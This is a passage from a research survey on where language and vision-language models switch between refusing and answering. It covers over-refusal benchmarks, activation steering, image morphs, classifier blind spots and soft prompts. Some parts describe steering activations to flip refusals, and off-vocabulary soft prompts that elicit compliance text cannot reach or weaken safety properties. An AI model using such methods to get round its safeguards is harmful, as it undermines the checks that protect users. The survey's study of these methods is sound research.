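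Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a similar pattern for a different type of refusal, in which a model says that it doesn't know a fact. On Qwen3-1.7B, three methods of finding a refusal direction gave vectors 50° to 81° apart that had much the same effect. Kazei added each one to the activation at the last token of the prompt and let the model write its reply. For one of the directions, these were the results on 30 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly:

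| Size of push relative to the activation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that open like a refusal | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Replies that refuse | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |

The boundary is at a push of 0.3 when measured by opening words, but there is no boundary in this range when measured by complete replies, because refusals never reach 50%. The model often began with a phrase such as "As of 2024" and then answered anyway. Forcing those opening words without changing any activations also turned about a third of the replies into refusals. Kazei did not test whether these directions match the ones for safety refusals, but the experiment gives a clear reason not to locate a refusal boundary from the first token alone.

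In reasoning models, the reasoning written before the reply also carries part of the decision, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found.

### From a flat boundary inside to a curved one at the input

Even if a model's refusal boundary is perfectly flat at some layer, it can have almost any shape at the input. Let $h(x)$ be the activation that input $x$ produces at that layer, and let the model refuse when $r \cdot h(x)$ exceeds a threshold $c$. The boundary at the input is then the set of all $x$ for which

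$$r \cdot h(x) = c.$$

The layers between the input and $h$ make this set curved in input space. The input direction that raises $r \cdot h$ fastest is $J(x)^{\top} r$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to the input. Because $J(x)$ varies with the input, the single refusal direction $r$ inside the model corresponds to a different direction at each input.

The S-shaped boundary used earlier to illustrate tracing can arise this way. Suppose that the early layers turn a point $(s,t)$ in a slice into the single number

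$$u = t - s^3 + 0.75\,s,$$

and that the model refuses when $u$ is positive. The rule inside the model could hardly be simpler, yet the boundary in the slice has two folds and a straight path can cross it three times. If the early layers computed $u = 1 - s^2 - t^2$ instead, the same rule would produce a round island of refusal. The finding of a single refusal direction therefore doesn't guarantee that each path has one crossing, or that the refused inputs form one connected region.

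Plots of activations can make the boundary look simpler than it is. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) projects the activations for many prompts onto a few main axes of variation and describes wrongly refused prompts as lying near the boundary between harmless and harmful ones. The paper chooses candidate prompts by their closeness to this boundary, which is a useful way to find them. But a prompt's position in the projection depends on which prompts the researcher included and doesn't show how far the input must move before the model's replies change.

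Crossings found on input paths would allow a more direct test. If the boundary at a layer is flat and perpendicular to $r$, then $r \cdot h$ should have the same value at every crossing, whichever prompts the path connects. A researcher could measure this value on many paths and compare its spread with its usual gap between refused and answered prompts. Fitting a new plane to the crossings would prove little, because an activation in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers, and some plane passes exactly through any 4,096 points in that space.

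### Test sets for over-refusal

Researchers can study a refusal boundary without any harmful requests, because models also refuse harmless requests whose wording resembles something dangerous, which is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* points out that "How to kill a python process" contains the phrase "how to kill a python", which sounds like a question about a snake. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example of a player who asks how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty.

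Some collections of such prompts are far larger than *XSTest*. OR-Bench has 80,000 in ten categories, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). Researchers often use smaller selections, such as the 962 manually filtered OR-Bench prompts used in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026).

Most of these collections don't pair a refused prompt with a harmless rewording that the model answers. Work on the boundary itself tends to pair harmless prompts with harmful ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) treats refusal as a probability, as a map would, but represents the boundary with pairs of prompts that share a topic and differ in intent.

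*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) introduces ParaGuard, the closest match to this topic. The researchers took 2,000 prompts from existing over-refusal sets, generated five paraphrases of each, and kept the paraphrases that passed automatic checks. The two Llama 2 models refused about 60% of the resulting prompts, while the other models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, refused 2% to 8%. These rates come from a search for refusal phrases, so they miss refusals worded differently. The automatic checks on meaning were also loose, so some paraphrases may ask for something slightly different from the original prompt.

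Anonto and colleagues also score how strongly each refusal contradicts the nearest accepted prompts. The score rises as the two prompts differ more in their tokens and probabilities, so two almost identical prompts with opposite outcomes would get a low score. Such a pair is the clearest contradiction and the most useful for locating a boundary. The groups of paraphrases are more useful than the score for this purpose.

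### A measurement on harmless pairs

The following measurement is a proposal. Researchers have tested its main parts separately, but no published study seems to have combined them.

Each pair of prompts consists of a harmless request that the model refuses and a plain rewording that it answers, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I stop a Python process?" Two people should confirm that both versions ask for the same thing. The prompts must have the same number of tokens and preferably differ in only one. The results would describe how a model reacts to alarming words, but its boundary around harmful requests could be wider or narrower.

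Finding pairs takes some searching. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, and at that rate 1,000 candidates would yield about a dozen refusals. One reply to each candidate is enough to find likely refusals, which then need a stricter check. If a model refuses a prompt 29 times out of 29, its true refusal rate is above 90% with 95% confidence. The model should likewise answer the rewording 29 times out of 29. A path between such clear-cut endpoints still has to cross the boundary.

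Everything except the changed word should stay the same, including the system prompt (the developer's instructions that come before the user's request). Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on five models. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three.

The path is a straight line between the embeddings of "kill" and "stop". The behavior function is the log-odds of a refusal opening, which a researcher can compute at 101 points along the path with one run each. The list of refusal openings should come from that model's own refusals. The researcher can use this scan to choose where to generate complete replies, then use those replies to determine where the model crosses between refusal and compliance.

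Harmless requests make these replies easier to label because the judge can check whether the reply gives a working way to stop the process. A reply that lectures the user and then gives the command counts as an answer, while one that recommends consulting an expert counts as a refusal. Replies that give only part of the method go into a middle category, which is used to define the strict and lenient crossings.

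At a temperature of 1, a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of five replies for 90.3% of Larsen's prompts, and three replies matched it for 94.8%. Most of those prompts were far from the boundary, where few replies are enough. On a path, one could draw 20 replies at each of 21 points, then 100 at each of seven points across the transition. The total would be 1,120 replies per pair, or 56,000 for 50 pairs, fewer than the 70,080 in Larsen's study.

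A second judge should label the replies from the transition, and the researcher should report how far each crossing moves under the new labels. One of Larsen's judges sometimes gave different labels to identical replies, so it makes sense to label each distinct text once, with the judge at temperature zero. People should also label a sample from the middle of the paths.

**Controls.** Besides the endpoint check, at least three other comparisons are necessary:

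- A path from "stop" to "end" connects two requests that the model answers. If refusals appear in the middle, blending itself can cause them.
- A path from "kill" to an artificial vector at the same distance as "stop", similar to the one in the Qwen3 experiment, tests whether the crossing only marks where "kill" loses its effect.
- At every point, the model should also answer an easy question about the sentence, such as which programming language it mentions. If it starts to get this wrong, it may no longer be reading the request normally, and a drop in refusals there would not count as ordinary compliance.

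## Continuous paths through images

No user can type the inputs between "kill" and "stop", but images largely avoid this problem. A digital photograph stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a blend of two photographs, once rounded, is also an image that anyone could save and upload to a chat service.

Rounding moves each value by at most half a level, or 0.2% of the full range. It also limits how finely a path can be divided, because a value that goes from 100 to 150 can take only 50 steps. But different values step at different points along the path, so a picture of 448 by 448 pixels, which has 602,112 values, changes much more finely than any one of them.

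### Double exposures and morphs

A straight path through pixel values blends two pictures pixel by pixel, regardless of what they show. Halfway between a photograph of a dog and one of a car, the dog and the car are both visible at half strength, like a double exposure. Few such pictures appear in training data. A description that mentions both objects would also be correct, so it is hard to define the point where the answer switches from "dog" to "car".

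Older morphing programs match features such as the eyes in two faces, warp one picture toward the other and fade between them. According to *Speed-Variation Distillation for Generative Modeling* (2026), they often need manual annotation and leave ghostly traces. A newer approach draws the path through the latent space of a generative model $G$, which turns a list of numbers (a latent vector) into a picture:

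$$x(s) = G\bigl((1-s)\,z_A + s\,z_B\bigr).$$

Here $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the latent vectors of the two endpoints. The pictures in between are usually plausible, but many generators work only on the kinds of pictures they were trained on. Recent methods therefore use large text-to-image models, which cover more subjects. One such method, DiffMorpher, fits a small set of extra weights to each endpoint picture and blends those weights as well as the latent vectors.

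The endpoint check still applies. If $G(z_A)$ only resembles the original photograph, the model under test may already answer differently at $s = 0$.

### Connected regions in image classifiers

Researchers worked out much of the geometry on image classifiers, which assign each picture a label from a fixed list. The behavior function is the difference between the scores of two labels. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) examines whether all inputs with the same label form one connected region. Its algorithm bends a path between two pictures with the same label until every point on the path has that label. It takes the midpoint between the pictures and, if the label there is different, makes the smallest change to the midpoint image that restores the label. If the path through this new point still leaves the region, the algorithm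 repeats these steps on each half.

They tested CaffeNet, an early classifier for the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection, on 1,000 pairs in each of three settings. One end of each path was an ordinary photograph. The other end was a second photograph with the same label, a photograph of something else altered so that CaffeNet gave it that label, or random noise altered in the same way. The algorithm found a path for all 1,000 pairs in each setting, so the true failure rate in each is probably below 0.3%. However, the algorithm checked only sampled points on each path.

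This means that a single region labeled "puma" can contain photographs of pumas, altered photographs of other things and altered noise. The regions are also not convex. A random blend of two pictures with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, while a blend of five or more usually lost it. In one example, the straight path between two pictures with the same label passed through four other regions, which a test of the endpoints alone would have missed.

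The same algorithm could search for a path between two refused images along which a vision-language model keeps refusing, but nobody seems to have tried this.

Fawzi and colleagues also measured how the boundary curves, using two smaller classifiers and pictures of 3,072 values each. Near real pictures, the boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, and different pictures shared many of the curved directions. The researchers collected 200 shared directions and measured the component of different changes along them. In one classifier, this component had 64% of the change's full length for small changes designed to flip the label, 25% for random noise and 10% for the difference between two pictures.

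A path from one picture to another therefore mostly avoids the directions in which the classifier is easiest to fool. The label can stay the same for a long way along the path even if a tiny change in another direction would flip it. Paiton and colleagues have since found boundaries close to natural pictures within large subspaces, across several architectures and datasets. So the distance to a crossing on a path between two pictures is a poor estimate of the distance to the nearest boundary point.

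### Moving while the confidence stays constant

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, moved from one photograph toward another while keeping the classifier confident in the original label. A level set is the set of inputs with the same confidence, and they call their method level-set traversal. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between the target picture and the current one, and let $g$ here be the gradient of the training loss for the original label. Each step is

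$$\Delta x_{\perp} = \eta\left(\Delta x - \frac{g\cdot\Delta x}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right),$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. The subtraction removes the part of the move that would change the confidence most. A small extra step against $g$ then makes up for any confidence lost to curvature, much as a corrector follows a predictor in continuation. Choosing a target picture selects one of the many possible directions along the level set at each step.

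The method turned a photograph of a goose into what people would call a Scottish terrier, while a normally trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, still labeled it "goose" with high confidence. The researchers repeated this with about 1,000 ImageNet photographs and five target images for each. The final pictures differed from their targets by a root-mean-square error of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2 of the 255 brightness levels. Even along the straight line from each original to its final picture, the classifier's confidence averaged 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the originals.

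If the classifier labels the real terrier photograph correctly, nearly the whole path from goose to terrier can stay inside the "goose" region, with the label changing only in the last two brightness levels. The crossing comes late because this path was built to avoid the boundary, so it doesn't show that an image must be a nearly complete terrier before the label changes.

Balasubramanian and colleagues measured classifiers' average confidence over triangles formed by an original picture and two of the final pictures. Training ResNet-50 to resist small adversarial changes raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83, which they take as evidence that such training makes a model insensitive to large changes that should affect its output. The same kind of training lowered the average from 0.68 to 0.59 for the transformer DeiT-S, partly because it also made the model less confident in the original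 pictures.

The method could follow a behavioral boundary if it kept the log-odds at zero instead of keeping confidence high. Balasubramanian and colleagues did not test this, and their models were classifiers with no option to refuse.

### Whether the switch is in the right place

A boundary's location doesn't show whether the model is wrong there. If a classifier misreads a "5" only when people can't read it either, it has no obvious fault. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, therefore looked for pairs of similar inputs where a system handles one correctly and the other incorrectly. They call the set of these pairs the frontier of behaviors.

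Their program, DeepJanus, converts a handwritten digit into smooth curves and moves the points that control them, so the altered digit still looks like pen strokes. For each digit, it computes the classifier's confidence in the correct label minus its highest confidence in any other label. An evolutionary search favors pairs in which this number is positive for one digit and negative for the other. The search also keeps the two digits in a pair close together and different pairs far apart, so the results cover more of the frontier.

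Riccio and Tonella compared a classifier with 99.1% accuracy and a poorly trained one with 84.3%. People correctly read 82 of 90 misclassified digits from the weaker classifier's frontier and 69 of 90 from the stronger one's. Most of the stronger classifier's failures were therefore still on readable digits, though people were much less sure of their answers. The contrast was clearer for a simulated self-driving car, where only 1 of 142 frontier roads for the better-trained system met American guidelines on how tightly a road may curve, compared with 56 of 229 for the other.

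Photographs are too complex to describe with a few curves, so later programs search latent spaces. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) introduced Mimicry, which blends two latent vectors of StyleGAN, an image generator, to move a picture toward the classifier's second most likely label for it. Each layer has its own blending weight, so the picture's shape can change while its colors stay the same. On ImageNet pictures, the starting label fell out of the classifier's top two in 7% of Mimicry's results, compared with 59% for an older program that adds random noise to latent vectors.

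Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, used bisection to find the smallest blend that changes the label. A latent path can also produce unnatural pictures, and people in their study accepted only 11 of 25 boundary digits as plausible. When the researchers first moved the latent vectors 40% of the way toward the generator's average, people accepted 20 of 25, but the digits became more alike. The same change raised the number of small color photographs accepted from 13 to 17. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) divided latent paths into ten segments and found a similar trade-off. Going farther along a path exposed more failures but could lose the original meaning.

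### Blending two descriptions

Text-to-image models can draw a path from two descriptions, such as "a truck" and "a cat". How smoothly the picture changes depends on where the blend takes place. The text reaches the picture through cross-attention, in which each part of the picture draws on keys and values computed from the text embedding. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Interpolation for Text-to-Image Diffusion*, point out that these keys are a linear function of the embedding $c$, so that

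$$W_K^{\top}\bigl((1-s)\,c_A + s\,c_B\bigr) = (1-s)\,K_A + s\,K_B,$$

and the same holds for the values. Blending the text embeddings is therefore the same as blending the keys and values in cross-attention. Evenly spaced blends gave unevenly spaced pictures, which could change little over a long stretch and a lot over a short one. He and colleagues got smoother sequences by also blending the keys and values in self-attention, through which parts of the picture influence each other and which had more effect on the layout. They also spaced the blends unevenly, which makes a sequence look smoother without changing the path.

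An abrupt change in a classifier's answer along such a path may come from the generator. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) blended the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit" and showed the 300 resulting pictures to people and eight classifiers. The classifiers generally switched to "rabbit" earlier and more sharply than people did. But the switch became sharper for people and most classifiers when the generator followed the text more strictly, so some of the sharpness came from the pictures. Measuring how much neighboring pictures differ in appearance, as He and colleagues did, would help separate abrupt changes in the pictures from abrupt changes in the model's answer.

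### Where vision-language models change their answers

Few studies follow a vision-language model's answers along a continuous series of images, and none seems to morph an image until a model switches from answering to refusing.

The closest study uses the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) rotated the drawing in one-degree steps and recorded the next-word probabilities of five LLaVA models. All five favored the duck when the drawing was upright, and a slight rotation made the rabbit more likely. They also generated 50 new ambiguous pictures in case the models had memorized the famous one. Depending on the model, the answer reversed at some angle for 37 to 44 of these pictures. Rotation avoids double exposures, since every picture on the path is an ordinary drawing, only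 rotated.

In the detailed tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave only about 10% of the probability near the crossing to replies that named more than one animal. For pictures that showed a duck and a rabbit side by side, the figure was at least 98%. The model could therefore name both animals, but near the boundary it usually picked one. Adding "It starts with 'r'" to the question also moved the boundary, making "rabbit" more likely. The main tests used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so current large models may behave differently.

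Other studies gradually remove information from a picture. Fog is a convenient case because it is itself a pixel blend:

$$I = J\,t + B\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-3.912\,z/V}.$$

Here $J$ is the clear pixel, $B$ is the brightness of the fog, $z$ is the distance to the object and $V$ is the visibility. Distant objects fade first, and no second photograph shows through. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) reduced $V$ from 250 m to 1.95 m in 1,000 pictures and asked five models with 2 to 5 billion parameters to identify an object from four options. Accuracy had fallen halfway to chance when $V$ was 12.1 to 15.9 m. At 1.95 m, four of the models were no more accurate than chance, but their average confidence was still 0.68 to 0.84.

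The models declined in time when the options included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". Their use of this option reached its halfway level at 1.1 to 1.6 times the visibility at which accuracy reached its halfway level. When the option was "I don't know", one model began declining too late, so the wording of the option moves the boundary between answering and declining.

These figures are averages over many pictures, and individual paths can be less orderly. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred pictures in seven steps and found that 29% to 48% of answers never changed, depending on the model. Some of the others changed and later changed back. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, saw similar reversals when they added noise or blur to medical images at 14 levels of severity. Some of MedGemma's responses alternated between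 correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, and bisection can miss such reversals.

Crossings are easier to find in models that label a picture by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of possible labels. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) represents a gradual change in a picture as a circular path through embedding space with angle $\varphi$. The difference between two labels' scores is then

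$$m(\varphi) = A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C,$$

with constants that depend on the labels and the path. Unless $m$ is zero everywhere, it crosses zero at most twice in a full turn, and a short formula gives the angles. A model that writes replies has no such formula.

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the most relevant result on refusals. Adding a blank image to a text request changed how often the model refused in 17 of 22 tested settings, with refusals becoming more common in some and less common in others. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests moved together, so the image shifted the threshold for refusing rather than helping the model tell the two apart. A study that morphs an image toward refusal should therefore keep an image in every prompt, including the baseline, because adding an image can move the boundary by itself.

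## Whether paths between discrete texts mean anything

A user could send a model a blend of two photographs, but not a point between "kill" and "stop". Whether a crossing at such a point matters depends on three claims: that a continuous path between the two prompts exists, that the model behaves coherently along it, and that the crossing predicts something about real text, such as which rewordings would change the model's behavior. The path exists because embeddings are lists of numbers, which can be averaged. The other two claims need evidence, and showing that the model behaves coherently doesn't establish that the crossing predicts anything about real text. A model could respond sensibly to every blend of two prompts and still switch at a point unrelated to how it treats any third prompt.

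### The arrangement of the tokens

It would be reassuring if a model's token embeddings lay on a smooth surface, which mathematicians call a manifold. A path along the surface would then pass only through places where a word could plausibly have been. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested this on four models by counting how many tokens lie within a distance $r$ of a chosen token. On a flat sheet, doubling $r$ multiplies the count by four. On a smooth surface of dimension $d$, the count grows as

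$$N(r) \approx C\,r^{d}, \qquad \log N(r) \approx \log C + d\,\log r,$$

so a plot of the two logarithms is a straight line with slope $d$. If the slope changes by more than chance would explain, at a significance level of 0.001, the token fails the test.

A second, more lenient test allows the slope to fall as $r$ grows. The slope falls this way for a long cable, which is three-dimensional up close but looks like a line from far away. A token fails this test only if the slope rises.

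| Model | Tokens | Fail the smooth-surface test | Fail the lenient test (short range, long range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 |

About one token in a thousand fails the first test, roughly as many as would fail by chance in an uncorrected test at this significance level. Some of the failures are real, because the smallest p-value for each model, after correction for the number of tests, is $3 \times 10^{-7}$ or lower. But the counts don't show how common irregular tokens are, especially since a token that passes may be irregular too. The variation in dimension is better evidence against a single smooth surface. In Mistral 7B, the estimated short-range dimension was 9 or lower for a quarter of the tokens and 220 or higher for another quarter.

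These results describe where the tokens are, and a network can be smooth between them even if they are arranged irregularly. Robinson and colleagues accept that the surrounding space is smooth, but argue that a language model operates only on the tokens. That is true in ordinary use, but a path experiment gives the model other vectors as well. Researchers can therefore still draw a path and find a crossing on it despite the irregularities.

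Irregular tokens make distances harder to interpret. Robinson and colleagues warn that distances measured along the token cloud may not match differences in meaning, so a boundary crossed a tenth of the way from "kill" to "stop" may not correspond to a small change in meaning. They also predict less stable replies to prompts that contain irregular tokens, although they did not measure any replies. Distance does carry some information, since *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025) found that nearby tokens lead to similar responses. A cautious experimenter would first test a model's vocabulary for irregular tokens and avoid using them as endpoints.

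### What training leaves undetermined

Language models normally see only real tokens during training, so the training loss never directly rewards a particular output for a blend. Suppose that the log-odds of refusal along a path are

$$g(s) = 4 - 8s + c\,\sin(\pi s).$$

The last term is zero at both ends, so changing $c$ doesn't change the model's behavior on the two real prompts. But the crossing is at 0.5 if $c = 0$, at 0.70 if $c = 2$ and at 0.30 if $c = -2$. If these models also give the same outputs on every other text, they have the same training loss.

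*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* also says of its own theory that training data determine the best predictor only for inputs that can occur in the data, and that a smooth continuation to other inputs need not be semantically correct. It doesn't help much that a transformer is analytic. The values of an analytic function on any interval, however short, determine it along the whole line, but real texts are isolated points and never fill an interval.

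The best reply is that $c$ can't be set separately for every path in a trained network, because one set of weights processes all texts and all blends. Any weights that put a bump between "kill" and "stop" would also affect thousands of other words, which is a good reason to expect some order between the real points. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, suspected that the space between tokens would be "highly jagged and unruly", because training never covers it. The paths researchers have measured mostly look more regular, with flat ends and a steep stretch between them.

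Smoothness is most informative close to a real prompt, where the output has had little room to change. It is least informative in the middle of a path, where the Qwen3 experiment found the steepest changes and where many crossings are likely to be. It also doesn't guarantee that two models agree. Nobody seems to have trained the same architecture on the same text from several random starts and compared where each copy crosses between the same prompts. If the crossings clustered, the text and the training method would be determining them in practice, even though the loss does not.

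### Soft prompts that do not translate into words

A trained soft prompt can affect a model very differently from the words nearest to its vectors. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large while also pulling each vector toward a word in an unrelated text. The 62 texts they used included instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On average, the nearest words reproduced at least 94% of the unrelated text on four of the five tasks, and accuracy fell by less than about 2%. The words nearest to a prompt trained to classify movie reviews could therefore form an instruction for a different task.

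Newer models give a similar result even when training doesn't pull the prompt toward a chosen text. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts to reproduce what models had gained from reinforcement learning, starting each vector at the embedding of a random token. Across six models, 84% to 100% of the vectors still had that token as their nearest word after training. In five of the models this was true even though the typical vector had turned by 70° to 75°, presumably because other tokens were even farther away. Looking up the nearest words would have recovered the random starting text and nothing about what training had added to the prompt.

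The sixth model, a version of GPT-OSS-20B, casts more doubt on the idea that inputs close to real tokens behave like them. Its vectors turned by less than 3° during training. Zhang and colleagues compared its next-token probabilities on math solutions with those of its teacher, the same model after reinforcement learning. The random starting tokens closed 2% of the gap between the two models, and the trained prompt closed 86.8%. The 256 small turns had a large combined effect, though the lengths of the vectors may also have changed.

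This prompt mainly made the model question and check its intermediate results. That behavior is easy to describe in words, but when Zhang and colleagues told the model to do it, they closed at most 2.1% of the gap. They tried only three instructions and a higher reasoning setting, so a better instruction might close more.

Patel and colleagues had found a conflict between effectiveness and readability in much smaller models. A program that searched for five-word text prompts reached 81% accuracy on movie reviews with prompts such as "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly". When they added a small reward for natural-sounding text, accuracy fell to 71%. When they rewarded only natural-sounding text, it fell to 50%, which is chance, because the search no longer selected for accuracy. These prompts consisted of real words, so even a point that someone can type may be far from anything a person would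 write.

Soft prompts can be partly translated into written instructions. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do this. On tasks left out of the training, the instructions kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for an earlier method. Correct descriptions of the tasks also scored far below the soft prompts, so poor translation explains only part of the loss. A soft prompt trained on 450 examples can learn details that a short description leaves out, such as the exact form of the answers.

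These results are a serious problem for paths between two trained soft prompts. The point where such a path crosses a boundary may not correspond to any readable prompt, and even the path's endpoints may be impossible to describe. The problem is milder for paths between two texts, because the endpoints are real texts and the points between them are simple averages that nobody has optimized to have an effect.

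Off-vocabulary inputs can elicit compliance that no text is known to elicit, so someone who can only type may be unable to reach a pocket of compliance on an embedding map. Such inputs can also improve a model's decisions about refusal. Zhang and colleagues raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on *XSTest* from 80.4% to 88.2% by combining four soft prompts trained for math, code, science and following instructions. But they warn that attaching a soft prompt may not preserve a model's safety properties, even though the weights stay the same.

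### Different paths between the same texts

Suppose that two prompts differ in two words. Let $u$ be the progress of the first word from its old embedding to its new one, let $v$ be the same for the second word, and suppose that the log-odds of refusal are

$$g(u,v) = 3 - 5u - v.$$

The position of the crossing depends on the path, even with the same model and the same two prompts. If both words change together, the model switches halfway along the path. If the first word changes completely before the second one starts, the model switches when the first word is 60% changed, which is 30% of the way along the path. In the opposite order, it switches 70% of the way along.

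All three crossings are on one boundary, the line $5u + v = 3$, so the boundary itself is well defined.

Researchers who explain models' predictions have had to make the same choice of path. A method called integrated gradients starts from an uninformative input, moves to the real one and adds up the slopes of the output along the way, giving each word credit for its share. The total doesn't depend on the path, because

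$$\int_{A}^{B} \nabla g \cdot dx = g(B) - g(A)$$

for any route from $A$ to $B$. The credit that each word receives can change with the route, though, and so can the place where $g$ reaches zero.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) measures how far the points on a path are from their nearest real words, and builds paths that stay close to real words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) spaces points evenly along the straight line and then looks for a real word near each one. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) moves one word along a straight line and keeps every other word at its true value. These methods were designed to explain models, but all three kinds of path could also be used to search for boundary crossings.

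Nobody seems to have compared the crossings on several paths between the same two prompts. The two paths in the Qwen3 experiment can't be used for this because they end at different points. A study of crossings should include at least the straight path and the two one-word-at-a-time orders, and report the range of crossings. If that range covers most of the path, a single figure such as 0.43 has little meaning.

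### Blends that a model rounds off

The evidence for coherent behavior is better than the evidence for a meaningful crossing. It includes the apple-banana blends that Marro and colleagues tested, and blends that Wu and colleagues studied over nearly a million steps of reasoning in QwQ-32B. Wu and colleagues found that the model's next-word predictions for a blend were usually almost identical to its predictions for the token with the most weight in that blend, and often completely different from its predictions for the token with the second most.

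This kind of coherence could make crossings less informative. If a model effectively rounds each blend to "kill" or "stop", every behavior that differs between the two words will switch at the same place, and the crossing will add nothing to what the endpoints already show about refusal.

To test this, the experimenter could also ask the model to repeat the blended word at each point on the path. If the refusals stop exactly where the repeated word changes from "kill" to "stop", rounding explains the crossing. If the model stops refusing while it still repeats "kill", a weakened "kill" no longer triggers refusal, and the crossing shows how much weakening that takes.

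Rounding isn't inevitable in transformers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs that small models trained from scratch to reason with continuous vectors could keep several possibilities open, and suggest that ordinary training on text teaches models to commit to one token. Blends may therefore be more informative in future models that reason in vectors, though they would also be more like those models' ordinary inputs.

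It may also be possible to turn a crossing back into text. *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2026) averages the embeddings of two example texts and places the result after an instruction to copy the input, so that the model writes it out as new text. The paper uses this method to produce training data, but an experimenter could also apply it to a crossing, send the resulting text back as an ordinary prompt, and measure how often the model refuses it. A refusal rate near one half would mean that the crossing has a counterpart in real text. If the model only writes out one of the two original prompts, this method has not found such a counterpart.

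### A boundary made only of text

A boundary can also be defined without embeddings. Each prompt is a point in a graph, and two prompts are connected if a single edit, such as replacing, inserting or deleting a word, turns one into the other. The boundary is the set of connections that join a refused prompt to an answered one.

Deleting one word turns "How can I kill a Python process?" into "How can I kill a Python?", and replacing one word turns that into "How can I kill a person?" If a model answers the first prompt and refuses the last, at least one of these edits must change its behavior, and testing the middle prompt shows which. On longer chains, bisection finds such an edit quickly. Once both ends have been tested, a chain of 16 edits takes four more tests.

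The graph is far too large to explore completely. A ten-token prompt in OLMo-7B has 503,030 possible single-token replacements, most of which produce nonsense. An experimenter would have to limit the edits, perhaps to 20 natural replacements for each word. With ten words, that leaves 200 neighbors, and the share of them that change the model's behavior measures how close the prompt is to the boundary. The choice of permitted edits affects this share, just as the choice of distance affects an embedding map.

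The boundary of the graph can also be traced. Take a prompt $A$ that the model refuses, a prompt $B$ that it answers, and a second edit that we can apply to both, giving $A'$ and $B'$. For example:

| | "kill" | "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| "Python" | $A$: How can I kill a Python process? | $B$: How can I stop a Python process? |
| "Linux" | $A'$: How can I kill a Linux process? | $B'$: How can I stop a Linux process? |

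A loop around these four prompts ends where it started, so the behavior must change an even number of times along it. Since it changes between $A$ and $B$, it must also change on at least one other side. If the model refuses $A'$ and answers $B'$, the boundary continues straight between them. If it answers both, the boundary turns and passes between $A$ and $A'$. The experimenter can then move to the next square and repeat, as in the triangle method for slices.

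If all four prompts have the same number of tokens and each edit replaces one token, the square is also a rectangle in embedding space, because the two edits change different rows of the prompt's embedding matrix. A slice through $A$, $B$ and $A'$ then has the real prompt $B'$ at its fourth corner. The experimenter can test an embedding map by checking whether a boundary drawn from the blended points in the middle predicts how the model treats $B'$, which hasn't yet been tried.

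A connection on the map represents only the two prompts at its ends. The refusal rate might fall from 99% to 1% between them, or from 51% to 49%, so the map should show both rates. A model should change its behavior when a one-word edit turns a harmless request into a harmful one. A change in behavior is evidence of a misplaced boundary only if the edit preserves the meaning of the request, and someone has to judge whether it does.

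The text graph and the embedding space can also differ in whether a region is connected. Two groups of answered prompts might be joined by a path of off-vocabulary inputs but still be separate for someone who can only type, because every chain of edits between them passes through a refusal.

### Quantities in a prompt

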